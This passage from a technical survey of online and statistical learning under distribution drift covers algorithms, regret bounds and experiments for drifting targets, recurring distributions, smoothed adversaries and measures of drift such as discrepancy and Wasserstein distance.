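A mistake on an input far from the learner's plane allows a large correction, while a mistake very close to it allows only a very small one. An unrestricted adversary could place every input close to the plane, but a λ-good distribution puts little probability there, because a thin band around the plane is covered by a small number of regions where nearby planes classify inputs differently, and each region has probability at most λ. So if the learner's error is high, some of its mistakes must be on inputs farther away, and the larger corrections bring its plane closer to the target.

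The resulting error is of order (dλ)^(1/4), the rate given earlier for uniform inputs, when γ is a constant fraction of λ and the run is long enough. Here the adversary may use a different λ-good distribution in every round, a case the better bound of Hanneke and colleagues does not cover. Unlike the threshold algorithm, the Modified Perceptron doesn't require the value of γ. But the proof for runs with large shifts assumes that the adversary fixes the times of those shifts in advance.

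Crammer and colleagues also compared four algorithms in simulations. In each run, they drew 5,000 Gaussian points in d dimensions, with d ranging from 5 to 500, and mapped them into 1,000 dimensions with a random matrix. The target vector changed after every point, either by a new random step (random drift) or by the same step each time (linear drift). They repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

The experiments included the standard and Modified Perceptrons and two variants designed to forget old data. The Shift Perceptron shrinks its weights after each mistake. The Randomized Budget Perceptron stores at most 300 of the examples it got wrong and drops one at random when it would exceed this limit.

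| Mistakes compared with the standard Perceptron | Random drift, d = 5 | Linear drift, d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Perceptron | about 4% fewer | 15% fewer |
| Shift Perceptron | about 2% more | 4% more (after 1,000 examples) |
| Randomized Budget Perceptron | 1.2% more | worse once over its limit |

The Modified Perceptron performed worse than the standard one for roughly the first 500 examples and better after that. It also made more mistakes than the standard Perceptron when d, the underlying dimension of the data, exceeded about 15 for random drift or 150 for linear drift. Crammer and colleagues could not explain this from their theory.

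Forgetting did not help either. The best settings found by tuning the two forgetting variants turned both into the standard Perceptron, so the experiments used other settings to show the variants' typical behaviour.

The simulated drift may have been unusually favorable to the standard Perceptron. Only the direction of the target vector affects the labels, and the vector tends to get longer as steps accumulate, so steps of the same size turn it less and less. With random drift, a typical step turns the target by at least 5 degrees at the start but by less than 1 degree after 5,000 points. The standard Perceptron's vector also tends to grow as it makes mistakes, so its corrections turn it by smaller angles as the target turns more slowly. These simulations therefore don't show how the algorithms would compare on a target that keeps turning at a constant rate, which the theory allows.

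## A small number of distinct distributions

The regret bounds for switching experts grow with every switch, even if the new best expert has been the best many times before. Yet many data streams return to earlier distributions. A shop may have one kind of customer on weekdays and another at weekends, so its data change twice a week but come from only two distributions. To describe such a stream, we need both the number of switches, S, and the number of distinct distributions, K (which denoted a number of switches in the previous section). After a year, S is about 104 and K is still 2. K is at most S + 1, but S can grow without limit even when K is 2.

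### Two concepts that take turns

Blum and Chalasani studied targets that switch back and forth between a small number of functions. In their oblivious models, the switches don't depend on the examples. Suppose a biased coin picks one of two functions at every step, choosing the first with probability 0.7. An input always gets the same label if the functions agree on it; otherwise its label is 1 with probability 0.7 or 0.3, depending on which function gives 1. The learner can't tell which function is active, but it can learn these probabilities and predict the more likely label. Blum and Chalasani relate their milder models to p-concepts, the name Kearns and Schapire had introduced for functions that assign each input a probability of the label 1.

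They give polynomial-time algorithms for switches between two k-DNF formulas. A k-DNF formula lists combinations of at most k conditions and gives the label 1 if any of these combinations holds. For example, a 2-DNF spam filter might flag a message that mentions a prize and has an unknown sender, or one that has an attachment and is marked "urgent".

In Blum and Chalasani's most adversarial model, a single adversary chooses both the switches and the examples. No learner can guarantee few mistakes in this model, since Helmbold and Long's coin-flipping adversary needs only two functions. Blum and Chalasani therefore compare the number of mistakes with the number of switches. A learner that already knew both functions would make at most one mistake per switch, because it could change to the other function after each mistake. Their randomized algorithm for two monotone disjunctions (functions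 that give 1 if at least one of certain yes/no variables is 1) comes close to this. The algorithm may also make queries, and with high probability its mistakes and queries together exceed the number of switches by at most a fixed polynomial in the number of variables. The learner thus has to learn the two functions only once. If every switch could bring a new target from a class of VC dimension d, each switch could cause about d/2 mistakes, however long the run.

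### Returning to an expert that did well before

Yoav Freund asked in 2000 whether a similar saving is possible for experts when the best expert changes often but always comes from a small pool. The earlier example, with 100 experts and nine switches, had about e^46 ways to choose the experts for the ten stretches. If the best sequence alternates between only two experts, there are 9,900 ways.

The fixed-share update can't take advantage of this, because it redistributes weight regardless of past performance. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, liken this kind of update to a weak restart. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, instead redistribute weight according to the learner's own history. After the usual loss update, the new weights are 1 − α times the current weights plus α times the average of all earlier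 weights.

An expert that led for half of the earlier rounds then keeps a weight of about α/2. With α = 0.0009 as before, that is 0.00045, about 50 times the minimum weight under fixed share. At the learning rate used before, an expert that is always right while the others are always wrong recovers from this weight in about 25 rounds instead of 37.

Their best guarantee is for a version that gives recent weights more influence than old ones. For logarithmic loss, its regret is at most about

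K ln N + 2S ln(T/S) + S ln K + S ln ln T,

where K is now the size of the pool. The corresponding bound for fixed share is about (S + 1) ln N + S ln(T/S). The cost of finding an expert among all N now arises K times instead of S + 1 times, but the cost of locating the switches has doubled. With 100 experts, the new bound is therefore worse, at about 165 compared with 118. With a million experts, it is about 184 compared with 210. The proof is pessimistic, because it counts only one earlier set of weights in favour of a returning expert, while in practice many of them favour it.

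The method doubles the switching term in the regret bound but needs far less computation than an exact approach, which would run fixed share on every possible pool. For pools of three among 20,000 experts, that would take four trillion weights. Finding the best sequence from a small pool is NP-complete even in hindsight. The version that uses the plain average stores only two numbers per expert, and it did essentially as well as the other version in experiments.

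In one of these experiments, three of 20,000 simulated experts took turns as the best in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, with each turn lasting 200 rounds. The best expert had an expected squared error of 0.0075 per round, and the others had 0.083. Fixed share lost about the same amount after every switch, whereas the new method lost less whenever an earlier expert returned. When ten experts took turns in three cycles, the new method was slightly worse than fixed share in the first cycle, when every expert was new, and clearly better afterwards.

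The memory can also build up over several short stretches. In another test, two experts took turns leading, the first for 200 rounds at a time and the second for 50. Fixed share did worse than ordinary exponential weights because 50 rounds were too few for the second expert's weight to recover. With the new method, that weight rose a little higher in each short stretch, and after five of them it could recover within 50 rounds.

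### At most K input distributions

Wu and colleagues apply the same count to the inputs instead of the target. In each of T rounds, the input comes from a distribution that may depend on the earlier inputs. At most K different distributions occur in a run, but they can be arbitrary and alternate in any order. The learner doesn't know the distributions or which one is being used in a given round. An adversary may choose the labels after seeing all the inputs, including future ones. The comparator is the single function in the class H with the lowest total loss over the run.

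For a class of VC dimension d and any convex loss of at most 1 per round, they prove a regret of order √(KTd log T). This covers the expected number of mistakes made by a learner that may randomize its predictions. Ignoring constants, the regret per round for d = 10 and a million rounds is about 0.017 with two distributions and 0.037 with ten.

At K = 1, the inputs are independent and identically distributed. At K = T, each input can have its own distribution, concentrated on a single point, so the adversary can choose every input freely. The bound is then larger than T and gives no useful guarantee. This is unavoidable in general, because learning with freely chosen inputs requires a finite Littlestone dimension (the largest number of inputs that an adversary can choose one by one, based on the earlier labels, so that every sequence of labels fits some function in H). Thresholds on an interval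 have infinite Littlestone dimension, because the midpoint game can go on forever.

Limiting the number of distributions makes a finite VC dimension sufficient for learning. The adversary needs a new input, and hence a new distribution, for each step of the midpoint game. With K distributions it can take only K steps, though it can stay at each one for as long as it likes.

For the lower bound, Wu and colleagues play this game on d separate copies of the interval at once, with random labels, and move to the next midpoints every T/K rounds. With d = 10, K = 10 and a million rounds, each of the 100 points comes up about 10,000 times. Any learner gets about half of the labels wrong. But the more common label at each point typically appears about 40 more times than it would in an even split, and the adversary always moves in the direction that lets one function give the more common label at every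 point. That function makes about 4,000 fewer mistakes than the learner. In general, the regret is at least √(KdT)/8 if T is at least 8Kd log(2Kd), so the upper bound is tight up to constants and a factor of √(log T).

None of this helps to track a changing target, because the comparator is a single function. For example, random guessing gives low static regret against Helmbold and Long's coin-flipping adversary. When each source has its own labelling rule, the bound is useful only if one function in H does well on all the sources. This may be possible if the source can be identified from the input.

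### Starting a new epoch when the inputs require it

The learner can't run exponential weights on an infinite class, but it can group functions that give the same labels to all inputs so far. The usual method does this at fixed rounds, such as 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps one function from each group until the next regrouping.

Wu and colleagues show how this fails with just two inputs and two functions that agree on the first input and disagree on the second. If only the first input appears until the last regrouping, the learner keeps one function and discards the other. The adversary then presents the second input for the remaining half of the run, labeled by the discarded function, and the learner is wrong every time. More frequent regrouping avoids this, but every restart of exponential weights adds regret. For any fixed timetable, the adversary can force regret of order T^(2/3), or about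 10,000 in a million rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a √T rate.

Their algorithm lets the inputs determine when to regroup:

1. At the start of an epoch, group the functions in H by their labels on all past inputs and keep one function from each group.
2. Predict with exponential weights on the functions kept.
3. After each round, check every discarded function against the one kept from its group. If any such pair has disagreed on more than √(Td log T/K) inputs in this epoch, start a new epoch.

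The check doesn't use the labels. In the example with d = 10 and two distributions, an epoch ends after about 8,300 disagreements, so within an epoch a discarded function can make at most about that many fewer mistakes than its representative. The regret against the kept functions is of order √(Ld log T) for an epoch of L rounds. If the number of epochs is of order K, summing both terms over the epochs gives the stated bound.

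To see why there are so few epochs, suppose first that all inputs come from one distribution. Two functions agree on the first i inputs and then disagree on E of the inputs up to round j. All orders of these j inputs are equally likely, and a random order puts all E disagreements after round i with probability at most e^(−iE/j). So j almost certainly has to be much larger than i for this to happen to any pair of functions in H. With K distributions, at least one must supply at least 1/K of the disagreements that end an epoch. In the example, that is about 4,150 disagreements, and the number of inputs from that distribution would have to grow about thirteenfold each time. Each distribution can therefore end only about six epochs in a million rounds.

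This argument works only if the share from one distribution is well above d log T, so K³d must be at most of order T^(1−ε)/log T for some fixed ε above zero. Ignoring constants, K can be at most 19 in the example even if ε is negligible. Wu and colleagues believe the condition on K³d is an artifact of the proof. The learner does not need to know K in advance. It can start with K = 1, then double K and restart whenever there are more epochs than the analysis allows.

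### Faster rates for some losses

For mixable losses, such as squared error and logarithmic loss, the regret need not grow with √T. A loss is mixable if a learner can combine experts with regret of only about the logarithm of their number. Wu and colleagues use this property in four steps.

1. Take a simple learner that always predicts with some function that fits all past labels. If one function in H supplied the labels, this learner would make at most about Kd log²T mistakes, up to a smaller logarithmic factor. Examples from the other distributions do no harm, as they only rule out more wrong functions.
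2. Create an expert for every small set of rounds. Each expert runs the simple learner, reverses its predictions in the chosen rounds, and treats the results as the true labels.
3. For any function in H, the expert whose chosen rounds are exactly the simple learner's mistakes reproduces that function perfectly.
4. There are about T^B ways to choose B rounds, so with B = Kd log²T the logarithm of the number of experts is about Kd log³T.

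The regret is therefore of order Kd log³T, again up to a smaller logarithmic factor, and for logarithmic loss it can't be lower than order Kd in general. Because of the logarithmic factors, this bound improves on the square-root bound only for very long runs. For K = 2 and d = 10, ignoring constants, the improvement begins after about three billion rounds. The same experts give a bound of about √(KTd log³T) for other bounded convex losses, without the condition on K³d.

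### Smoothed adversaries

Limiting how strongly the adversary can concentrate the inputs is a more flexible restriction. A distribution is σ-smooth relative to a base distribution μ if no event is more than 1/σ times as likely under it as under μ. A smoothed adversary may choose a new σ-smooth distribution in every round, based on all previous rounds. With σ = 1, every input comes from μ, and as σ approaches zero the restriction disappears.

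Any K distributions are 1/K-smooth relative to their average, meaning that no event is more than K times as likely under one of them as under the average. If an event has probability p under one distribution, it has probability at least p/K under the average, because its probabilities under the others are nonnegative.

Results for smoothed adversaries thus apply to K distributions with σ = 1/K, provided the distributions are fixed before the run. Wu and colleagues also allow the distributions to depend on earlier inputs. For example, the first input may be uniform between 0 and 1, and all later inputs may repeat it. Only two distributions occur in any run, but no single μ can give every possible point enough probability. Conversely, a smoothed adversary can use a different distribution in every round, so neither model contains the other.

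Most early work on smoothed adversaries assumed that the learner knows μ or can sample from it. The learner can then choose a finite set of functions in advance such that every function in H is close to one of them under μ, and hence under every smooth distribution. The regret is about √(dT log(T/σ)), so with K known distributions, the quantity under the square root grows by a factor of only about log K. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, point out that the regret cannot depend only logarithmically on σ when μ is unknown, even with unlimited computing time.

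For an unknown μ, Wu and colleagues had a bound only for thresholds, of order T^(3/4), and left general classes of finite VC dimension open. Block and colleagues showed that a learner can use the function that best fits the past if some function in H gives the average label of each input. For classes of VC dimension d, the total squared error is then at most of order √(dT)/σ, up to logarithms. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, removed the assumption about labels and improved the rate to √(dT/σ), again up to logarithms. With σ = 1/K, this matches the rate Wu and colleagues found for K distributions, but it doesn't require their side condition.

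Blanchard also proves that on some classes every learner makes at least on the order of √(dT(1 − σ)/σ) mistakes, even if a fixed function in H labels every input correctly. A smoothed adversary can force this many on thresholds, for example. Suppose μ gives probability 1/2 to one uninformative input and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 successive points of a midpoint game. With σ = 1/2, the adversary can double any probability. It presents the current midpoint with probability 1/1,000 and the uninformative input otherwise, and moves to the next midpoint once the current one has come up. Each point takes about 1,000 rounds, so the game lasts about a million rounds, and the learner makes about 500 mistakes.

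A learner that knew μ would do much better, because it could tell from the positions of the later points which side of each earlier point the threshold is on. The adversary also needs about 1,000 different distributions. When K is fixed, the simple learner from the previous subsection makes a number of mistakes that grows only as a power of log T.

For the same reason, the faster rates for mixable losses don't carry over to smoothed adversaries with an unknown μ. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, prove a regret bound of about √(dT/σ) for squared error, where the responses are arbitrary but bounded and d is a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. For linear predictors with at least two variables, they show that no learner can avoid the √T if σ is below 1. With one variable, or with σ = 1, the regret grows logarithmically.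 Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, find the same √(dT/σ) rate for logarithmic loss, where d is a related measure of the class's complexity. They assume that some function in the class gives the true label probabilities, and prove that the rate is essentially the best possible for some natural classes.

| Restriction on the inputs | Regret, general bounded loss | Regret, mixable loss |
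|---|---|---|
| K unknown distributions | √(KdT) | Kd |
| σ-smooth, μ known | √(dT log(1/σ)) | d log(1/σ) |
| σ-smooth, μ unknown | √(dT/σ) | √(dT/σ) |

These rates omit constants and logarithms of T. They also don't account for computing time, which makes several of the algorithms impractical. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the adaptive-epoch algorithm may have to keep up to about 10^54 functions.

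In *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026) reduce the task to one ordinary fitting problem per round. Choosing the function that best fits the past is too unstable when labels are arbitrary, because a single label can change the choice completely. Their learner therefore adds fresh Gaussian noise to the score of every past example before fitting a function. It doesn't need μ, σ or the length of the run as inputs, and its regret is about d√(T/σ), which is √d times the best possible rate. The fitting problem can be hard, for example for half-spaces with noisy labels, but standard training methods already solve it approximately in many applications.

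## Whether L1 distance is the right measure of drift

Bartlett's model limits how far the joint distribution of inputs and labels can move in total variation, which is half the L1 distance. This limit applies equally to all changes, whether or not they affect the learner's predictions. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore proposed to measure drift by discrepancy, the largest change in the expected loss of any function in the learner's class. With either measure, the examples are independent, inputs and labels may both drift, and the goal is a small loss on the next distribution.

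### The case for L1

Total variation is also the largest change in the average of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1. If two distributions are 0.01 apart in total variation, no function's error rate can differ between them by more than 0.01, and for a loss between 0 and M, no expected loss can differ by more than 0.01 × M. This holds for every class and every bounded loss, so one can set a limit on total variation before choosing either. A limit on discrepancy may have to change whenever someone adds a feature to the model, because discrepancy depends on the class.

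Barve and Long proved a matching lower bound for the L1 limit, so no learner can improve on the rate (dΔ)^(1/3) without further assumptions about the drift.

### Changes that don't matter to the learner

Suppose a spam filter receives only English messages in the first week and only French ones in the second. In both weeks, 40% of messages contain many links, and 80% of these are spam, compared with 10% of the rest. The two weeks have no message in common, so the L1 distance between them is 2, the largest possible value.

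| Filter | Error in week 1 | Error in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag messages with many links | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Flag nothing | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Flag everything | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Flag messages with few links | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Flag English messages with many links and French ones with few | 0.14 | 0.86 |

If the class contains only the first four filters, the discrepancy is zero and the old data are as useful as new data, although a bound based on L1 distance would treat the old data as worthless. Adding the fifth filter raises the discrepancy to 0.72. The increase is justified because that filter fits the first week as well as any other but fails in the second.

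Mohri and Muñoz Medina give an example in which two tall rectangles, one above the other, overlap only slightly, and the functions in the class depend only on the horizontal coordinate. If the rectangles are 100 units tall and overlap by two units, the L1 distance between the uniform distributions on them is 1.96, but the discrepancy is zero.

They also object that L1 distance is hard to estimate from samples. Two samples of 1,000 emails from the same week may share no messages, in which case the L1 distance between the samples is 2 even though the true distance is zero. Discrepancy is easier to estimate because it only requires comparing the error rates of functions in the class. With n examples from each distribution, the estimate is accurate to about √(d/n).

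### Discrepancy with and without labels

The labelled discrepancy between two distributions D and D′ is the largest value of |L_D(h) − L_D′(h)| over all functions h in the class H, where L_D(h) is the expected loss of h under D.

The unlabelled discrepancy instead compares pairs of functions in H. For yes/no labels, it is the largest change in the probability that two functions disagree on a random input. Estimating it requires only inputs, which are often much easier to get than labels. If one fixed function in H labels every example correctly, the error of any h in H is the probability that it disagrees with that function, so the labelled discrepancy is at most the unlabelled one.

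This relation fails if the labelling rule changes. In Helmbold and Long's model, the target moves while the inputs keep the same distribution, so the unlabelled discrepancy is always zero. A learner that relied on it would keep all its old examples, even those whose labels had become wrong.

Discrepancy can be zero between different distributions, but it satisfies the triangle inequality, so if it is at most Δ per step, it is at most iΔ after i steps, as with total variation. The earlier window calculation therefore still gives an excess error of order (dΔ)^(1/3).

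That rate is also the best possible for discrepancy. In the lower bound with slowly biased coins, the error of the function that always predicts the side becoming less likely rises by Δ per step, so the discrepancy equals the total variation. Mazzetto and Upfal state their version of the lower bound directly in terms of discrepancy. Measuring drift by discrepancy can therefore make Δ much smaller, but it doesn't make the error grow more slowly with Δ.

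### A bound that uses the actual drift

Mohri and Muñoz Medina also replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Each of T examples is given an independent random sign, +1 or −1, and the Rademacher complexity R is the expected value of the largest average of sign × loss that any function in H achieves. R is zero for a single function and 1/2 for a class that can label all the examples in every way. For a class of VC dimension d, it is at most of order √(d/T), but it can be smaller for favourable distributions. It also applies to real-valued predictions.

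With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every function in H at once:

current expected loss ≤ average loss on the T examples + 2R + average discrepancy + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2T)).

The average discrepancy is the labelled discrepancy between each past distribution and the next one, averaged over the T steps. The last term is 0.039 for 1,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05.

1. Let G be the largest amount by which any function's current expected loss exceeds its average loss on the examples. Replacing one example changes G by at most M/T. By McDiarmid's inequality, G is then unlikely to exceed its expected value by more than the last term of the bound. This inequality requires independent examples, but they may come from different distributions.
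2. Split the gap for each function into two parts. One is the difference between its current expected loss and its average expected loss under the past distributions. The other is the difference between that average and the loss observed on the examples.
3. The first part is at most the average discrepancy, by definition.
4. For the second part, pair each example with an imaginary one from the same distribution, as in the counting proof for rare changes. Since the two can swap places, one can attach a random sign to each difference in loss. The expected maximum is then at most 2R.

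The discrepancy term can't be smaller in general. If the past distributions are all the same and only the next one differs, the loss of some function in H changes by essentially the full discrepancy.

### Weighting past hypotheses

The bound for equal weights suggests giving less weight to data from distributions that differ more from the next one. Mohri and Muñoz Medina apply this idea to the functions an online learner produces. The learner processes the examples in order and has function h_t when example t arrives. The final predictor is a weighted average of h_1, …, h_T. The loss must be convex in the prediction, as squared error is, so that the final predictor's loss is at most the weighted average of the individual losses.

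Each function has a cost, which is its loss on example t plus the discrepancy between distribution t and the next one. The weights minimize

λ × (sum of squared weights) + (weighted sum of costs),

subject to being nonnegative and adding up to 1. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The first term discourages the learner from relying on a few functions whose low losses may be luck. In the solution, the weight falls linearly with the cost and is zero above some cutoff. For λ = 0.2 and three functions with costs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the weights are 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

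The theorem behind this method applies to weights fixed in advance, but the program chooses them after seeing the losses, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't fully cover it.

The experiments used simulated regression data with two-dimensional Gaussian inputs. At each step, the mean of the inputs moved by up to 0.1 in each coordinate, and the vector that determined the correct answers turned by a random angle. The online learner was the Widrow-Hoff algorithm, which slightly adjusts a linear predictor after each example. Mohri and Muñoz Medina compared their weighted average with a plain average of all the functions and an average of the last 100. They tested each final predictor on 100 new points and repeated the experiment 50 times.

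The weighted average did best in their plot, which covers sample sizes from 100 to 900. All three methods got worse as the sample size grew, which they attribute to the inputs drifting farther from the origin, where squared errors are larger. More importantly, they gave the program the true discrepancies, which neither baseline used. The results show that knowing the discrepancies helps, but not that a learner could estimate them well enough to benefit.

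### One example per distribution is too few

In the standard drift model, as Mazzetto and Upfal point out, the learner can't estimate the discrepancies between individual steps because it gets at most one example from each distribution. For example, under Helmbold and Long's coin-flipping adversary, the labelled discrepancy between consecutive steps is 1 about half the time. A fixed source with coin-flip labels always has zero discrepancy between steps, but it produces exactly the same kind of data, so no method can tell the two apart.

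The bound is still valid in this setting, since a limit on discrepancy, like a limit on L1 distance, may come from outside knowledge. The learner can no longer measure step-by-step drift from the data, but it can still compare longer stretches, which is the basis of the adaptive windows in the next section.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina suggest treating the distribution as fixed over some period, such as a day for spam. The learner could then collect many unlabelled messages each day and use them to estimate the unlabelled discrepancy. But this works only if the labelling rule stays the same and some function in H matches it, at least approximately.

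Computing the discrepancy between two samples can also be hard. When the labels are yes/no and the class H contains the opposite of each of its functions, Mazzetto and Upfal adapt a known trick. They flip all the labels in one of two equally large samples, combine the samples, and find the function in H with the lowest error on the combined data. The discrepancy between the samples is 1 minus twice that error, so it is zero if the function gets half of the examples wrong and 0.72 if it gets 14% wrong.

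The computation is therefore as hard as finding the function that makes the fewest mistakes on noisy data, which is intractable for many function classes. It is easier for linear regression with squared error, where it amounts to minimizing a quadratic function over a ball, and efficient algorithms for that are known.

Even the exact discrepancy may be too pessimistic. *Beyond Discrepancy: A Closer Look at the Theory of Distribution Shift* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) makes this point about distributions that share no inputs but are related in some deeper way. In the spam example, links mean the same thing in both languages, but the discrepancy for the larger class is still 0.72. A learner given this relation could safely reuse the English messages.

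### Reweighting several examples per period

Awasthi and colleagues assume that the learner has many labelled examples from each past period and a moderate number from the target period, the one it must predict. The learner can then estimate labelled discrepancies without assuming that the labelling rule is fixed or that the drift is slow. With 3,000 examples from a past period and 400 from the target period, the estimate's error is on the order of √(1/3,000 + 1/400), or about 0.05.

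The small target sample causes most of this error. To reduce it, Awasthi and colleagues also estimate the discrepancy between neighbouring past periods, where both samples are large. These estimates limit how much the discrepancy to the target can change from one period to the next, so the learner can correct estimates of it that change by more than that.

Their bound has the same form as the earlier one, with a weight on each example. A second version holds for all weights at once, so unlike the 2012 theorem, it allows the learner to choose the weights after seeing the data. This version has extra terms that grow as the weights move away from a reference choice, such as equal weights on the target examples alone.

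The resulting algorithm, DRIFT, chooses the predictor and the weights together. It minimizes the weighted loss plus the weighted discrepancies, with penalties for complex predictors, concentrated weights, and weights far from the reference weights. SDRIFT, the simplified version used in all the experiments, alternates between fitting the predictor with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with the predictor fixed. Each step is a convex problem if the loss is convex, but the combined problem generally isn't, so SDRIFT may not find the best solution.

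Unlike a window, this method can skip a bad period and use an older one. If two distributions alternate and the target comes from the first, the periods from the first have discrepancy zero and can receive most of the weight. In a simulation with three periods of 120 examples, the first and third had the same distribution, and some labels in the second had their signs reversed. SDRIFT gave the second period less weight as the share of reversed labels rose. Even when all the labels in that period were reversed, SDRIFT did better than training on the third period alone.

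Awasthi and colleagues also tested SDRIFT on nine prediction tasks. The baselines included the 2012 method, weights that decay exponentially for older periods, and BSTS, a Bayesian time-series model. The table gives squared errors for the first five tasks (lower is better) and accuracies for the last four (higher is better). A value of 1 equals the performance of training only on the target period.

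| Task | 2012 method | Exponential weights | BSTS | SDRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Flight delays | 1.41 | 0.98 | 0.945 | 0.94 |
| Gas sensors | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| News popularity | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Road traffic | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| STAGGER (synthetic) | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Electricity prices | 0.84 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
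| Room occupancy | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Adult income | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

SDRIFT had the best average result on every task except room occupancy. Four other baselines, designed for domain adaptation, never beat it. The 2012 method did worse than training on the target period alone in seven of the nine tasks. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this to its first stage, in which an online learner produces predictors in a single pass. They say these predictors are often too weak for any weighting to fix.

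Most of SDRIFT's gains over exponential weights are a few percent, and some differences are within the variation between data splits. SDRIFT also used extra labelled examples from the target period to choose its settings, often more than it trained on. For electricity prices, it used about 600 to choose settings and 400 to train. Simply training on all of these examples might close some of the smaller gaps.

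The tasks are also only loosely related to drift. In six of them, the "periods" are hours of the day, weekdays, calendar months or, for income, levels of education. The experiments therefore mainly show that discrepancy helps pick out useful groups of data, whether or not the groups follow one another in time.

### Wasserstein distance

L1 distance also ignores how far apart outcomes are. If daily demand for a product was always 100 units and is now always 101, the L1 distance is 2, the same as if demand had risen to 10,000. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 unit in the first case and 9,900 in the second.

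The Wasserstein distance suits losses that change gradually with the outcome. Suppose a shop loses 9 euros for each unit it is short and 1 euro for each unit left over. If demand moves by a Wasserstein distance of 1, the expected cost of any order changes by at most 9 euros. In general, the discrepancy is at most the Wasserstein distance times the steepest slope of the loss. This bound doesn't apply to the yes/no error, which jumps between 0 and 1. If every input moves from just left of a threshold to just right of it, the Wasserstein distance is tiny, but a function can go from always right to always wrong.

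Several recent papers use this distance for problems other than steady drift. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) covers a single shift between training and use, while *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies shifts caused by the decision-maker's choices.

The closest counterpart to Bartlett's model is in *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025). A decision-maker sees one observation from each distribution, and consecutive distributions are at most Δ apart in Wasserstein distance. The decision-maker forms a weighted empirical distribution from the past observations and chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over all distributions within a radius ε of it. The radius must be large enough that the next distribution lies within it with high probability.

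For the basic form of the distance, the best weights under Keehan and colleagues' bound fall linearly with age and reach zero at age ε/Δ. The 2012 quadratic program gives the same triangular shape if discrepancy grows steadily with age and all losses are equal. With ε/Δ = 100, the triangle covers the last 99 observations, while the best equal-weight window covers about 66. Keehan and colleagues prove that triangular weights do at least as well in their bound as the best window or exponential smoothing, for this drift pattern and a range of others.

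Over an intermediate range of drift rates, the required radius scales as Δ^(1/3) and the number of observations used scales as Δ^(−2/3), the same exponents as for agnostic learning under an L1 limit. For very slow drift, though, the bound depends on the dimension of the outcomes, because in high dimensions the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source distribution shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. With ten-dimensional outcomes, the radius in the bound scales only as Δ^(1/15), so halving it would require drift about 33,000 times slower, compared with eight times slower under the cube-root rate.

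## Whether the learner must know how fast the data change

The best window size for bounded drift depends on the drift rate Δ. With noisy labels and d = 10, it is about 2,900 examples if the joint distribution of inputs and labels moves by 0.00001 per step, but about 136 if it moves by 0.001. The classical results assume that the learner knows Δ. In practice the learner rarely knows Δ and can't estimate the movement between steps from one example per distribution.

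A rough guess of the drift rate is often good enough. If the learner guesses an eighth of the true rate, its window is four times too long, and the sum of statistical and drift error is 67% above its minimum. If it guesses eight times the true rate, the sum is 42% above the minimum. Larger mistakes increase the error much more. When the true rate is 0.00001, a guess 1,000 times too high shortens the window to 29 examples and raises the error from 0.088 to 0.59. A guess 1,000 times too low makes the window so long that the bound on the error exceeds 1.

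If the drift rate varies over time, no single guess of it is right. Hanneke and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, point out that a full list of drift rates has about as many entries as there are examples. Using one constant bound instead is simpler, but then the learner can't guarantee that its average excess error goes to zero.

### Counting mistakes when labels are noise-free

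Hanneke and colleagues solved the problem in 2015 for Helmbold and Long's noise-free moving target. The target may move by a different amount at every step, and the learner knows none of these amounts.

Without noise, the current target disagrees only with labels that are out of date. A well-chosen window contains few of these, so a learner can look for the longest window on which some function in H makes few mistakes. On a window of length m, it allows at most a constant times d log(m/d) + log(1/δ) mistakes. For d = 10, ignoring the constant and the δ term, that is 46 mistakes in the last 1,000 examples and 115 in the last million.

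The function must also stay within the limit on every shorter window that ends at the present. Otherwise, a function could fit almost all of a million examples and be wrong on the last 115, which matter most. With this condition, it can be wrong on only about 24 of them.

The learner uses the function that stays furthest below the limits, relative to their size. The proof compares it with the current target.

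1. Let m\* be the longest window on which the current target satisfies the condition. The target belongs to H, so the learner's window is at least this long.
2. The learner's function also stays within the limit on the last m\* examples, because the condition covers every shorter window.
3. As in Helmbold and Long's proof, the two functions therefore disagree on at most twice the permitted number of these m\* inputs.
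4. With high probability, they then disagree on a new input with probability of order (d log(m\*/d) + log(1/δ))/m\*.

The learner's window may be much longer than m\*, but this does no harm. For any sequence of drift rates, the error is at most a constant times the smallest value, over all m, of

average drift since the last m targets + (d log(m/d) + log(1/δ))/m.

The first term is the average, over the last m targets, of the sum of the drift rates from each target to the present one. It is essentially the bound for a learner that knows all the drift rates.

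Suppose the target moved by 0.001 per step until 5,000 steps ago and has moved by 0.000001 per step since then. For d = 10, a learner that relies on the limit of 0.001 would use 100 examples and have an error of about 0.1. The adaptive learner can use the last 3,200 examples, since they all come from the slow period, and its error is about 0.003, ignoring constants and logarithms.

But the constants are large. The proof multiplies the permitted number of mistakes by at least 145, so when d = 10, any function passes on any window shorter than about 10,000 examples.

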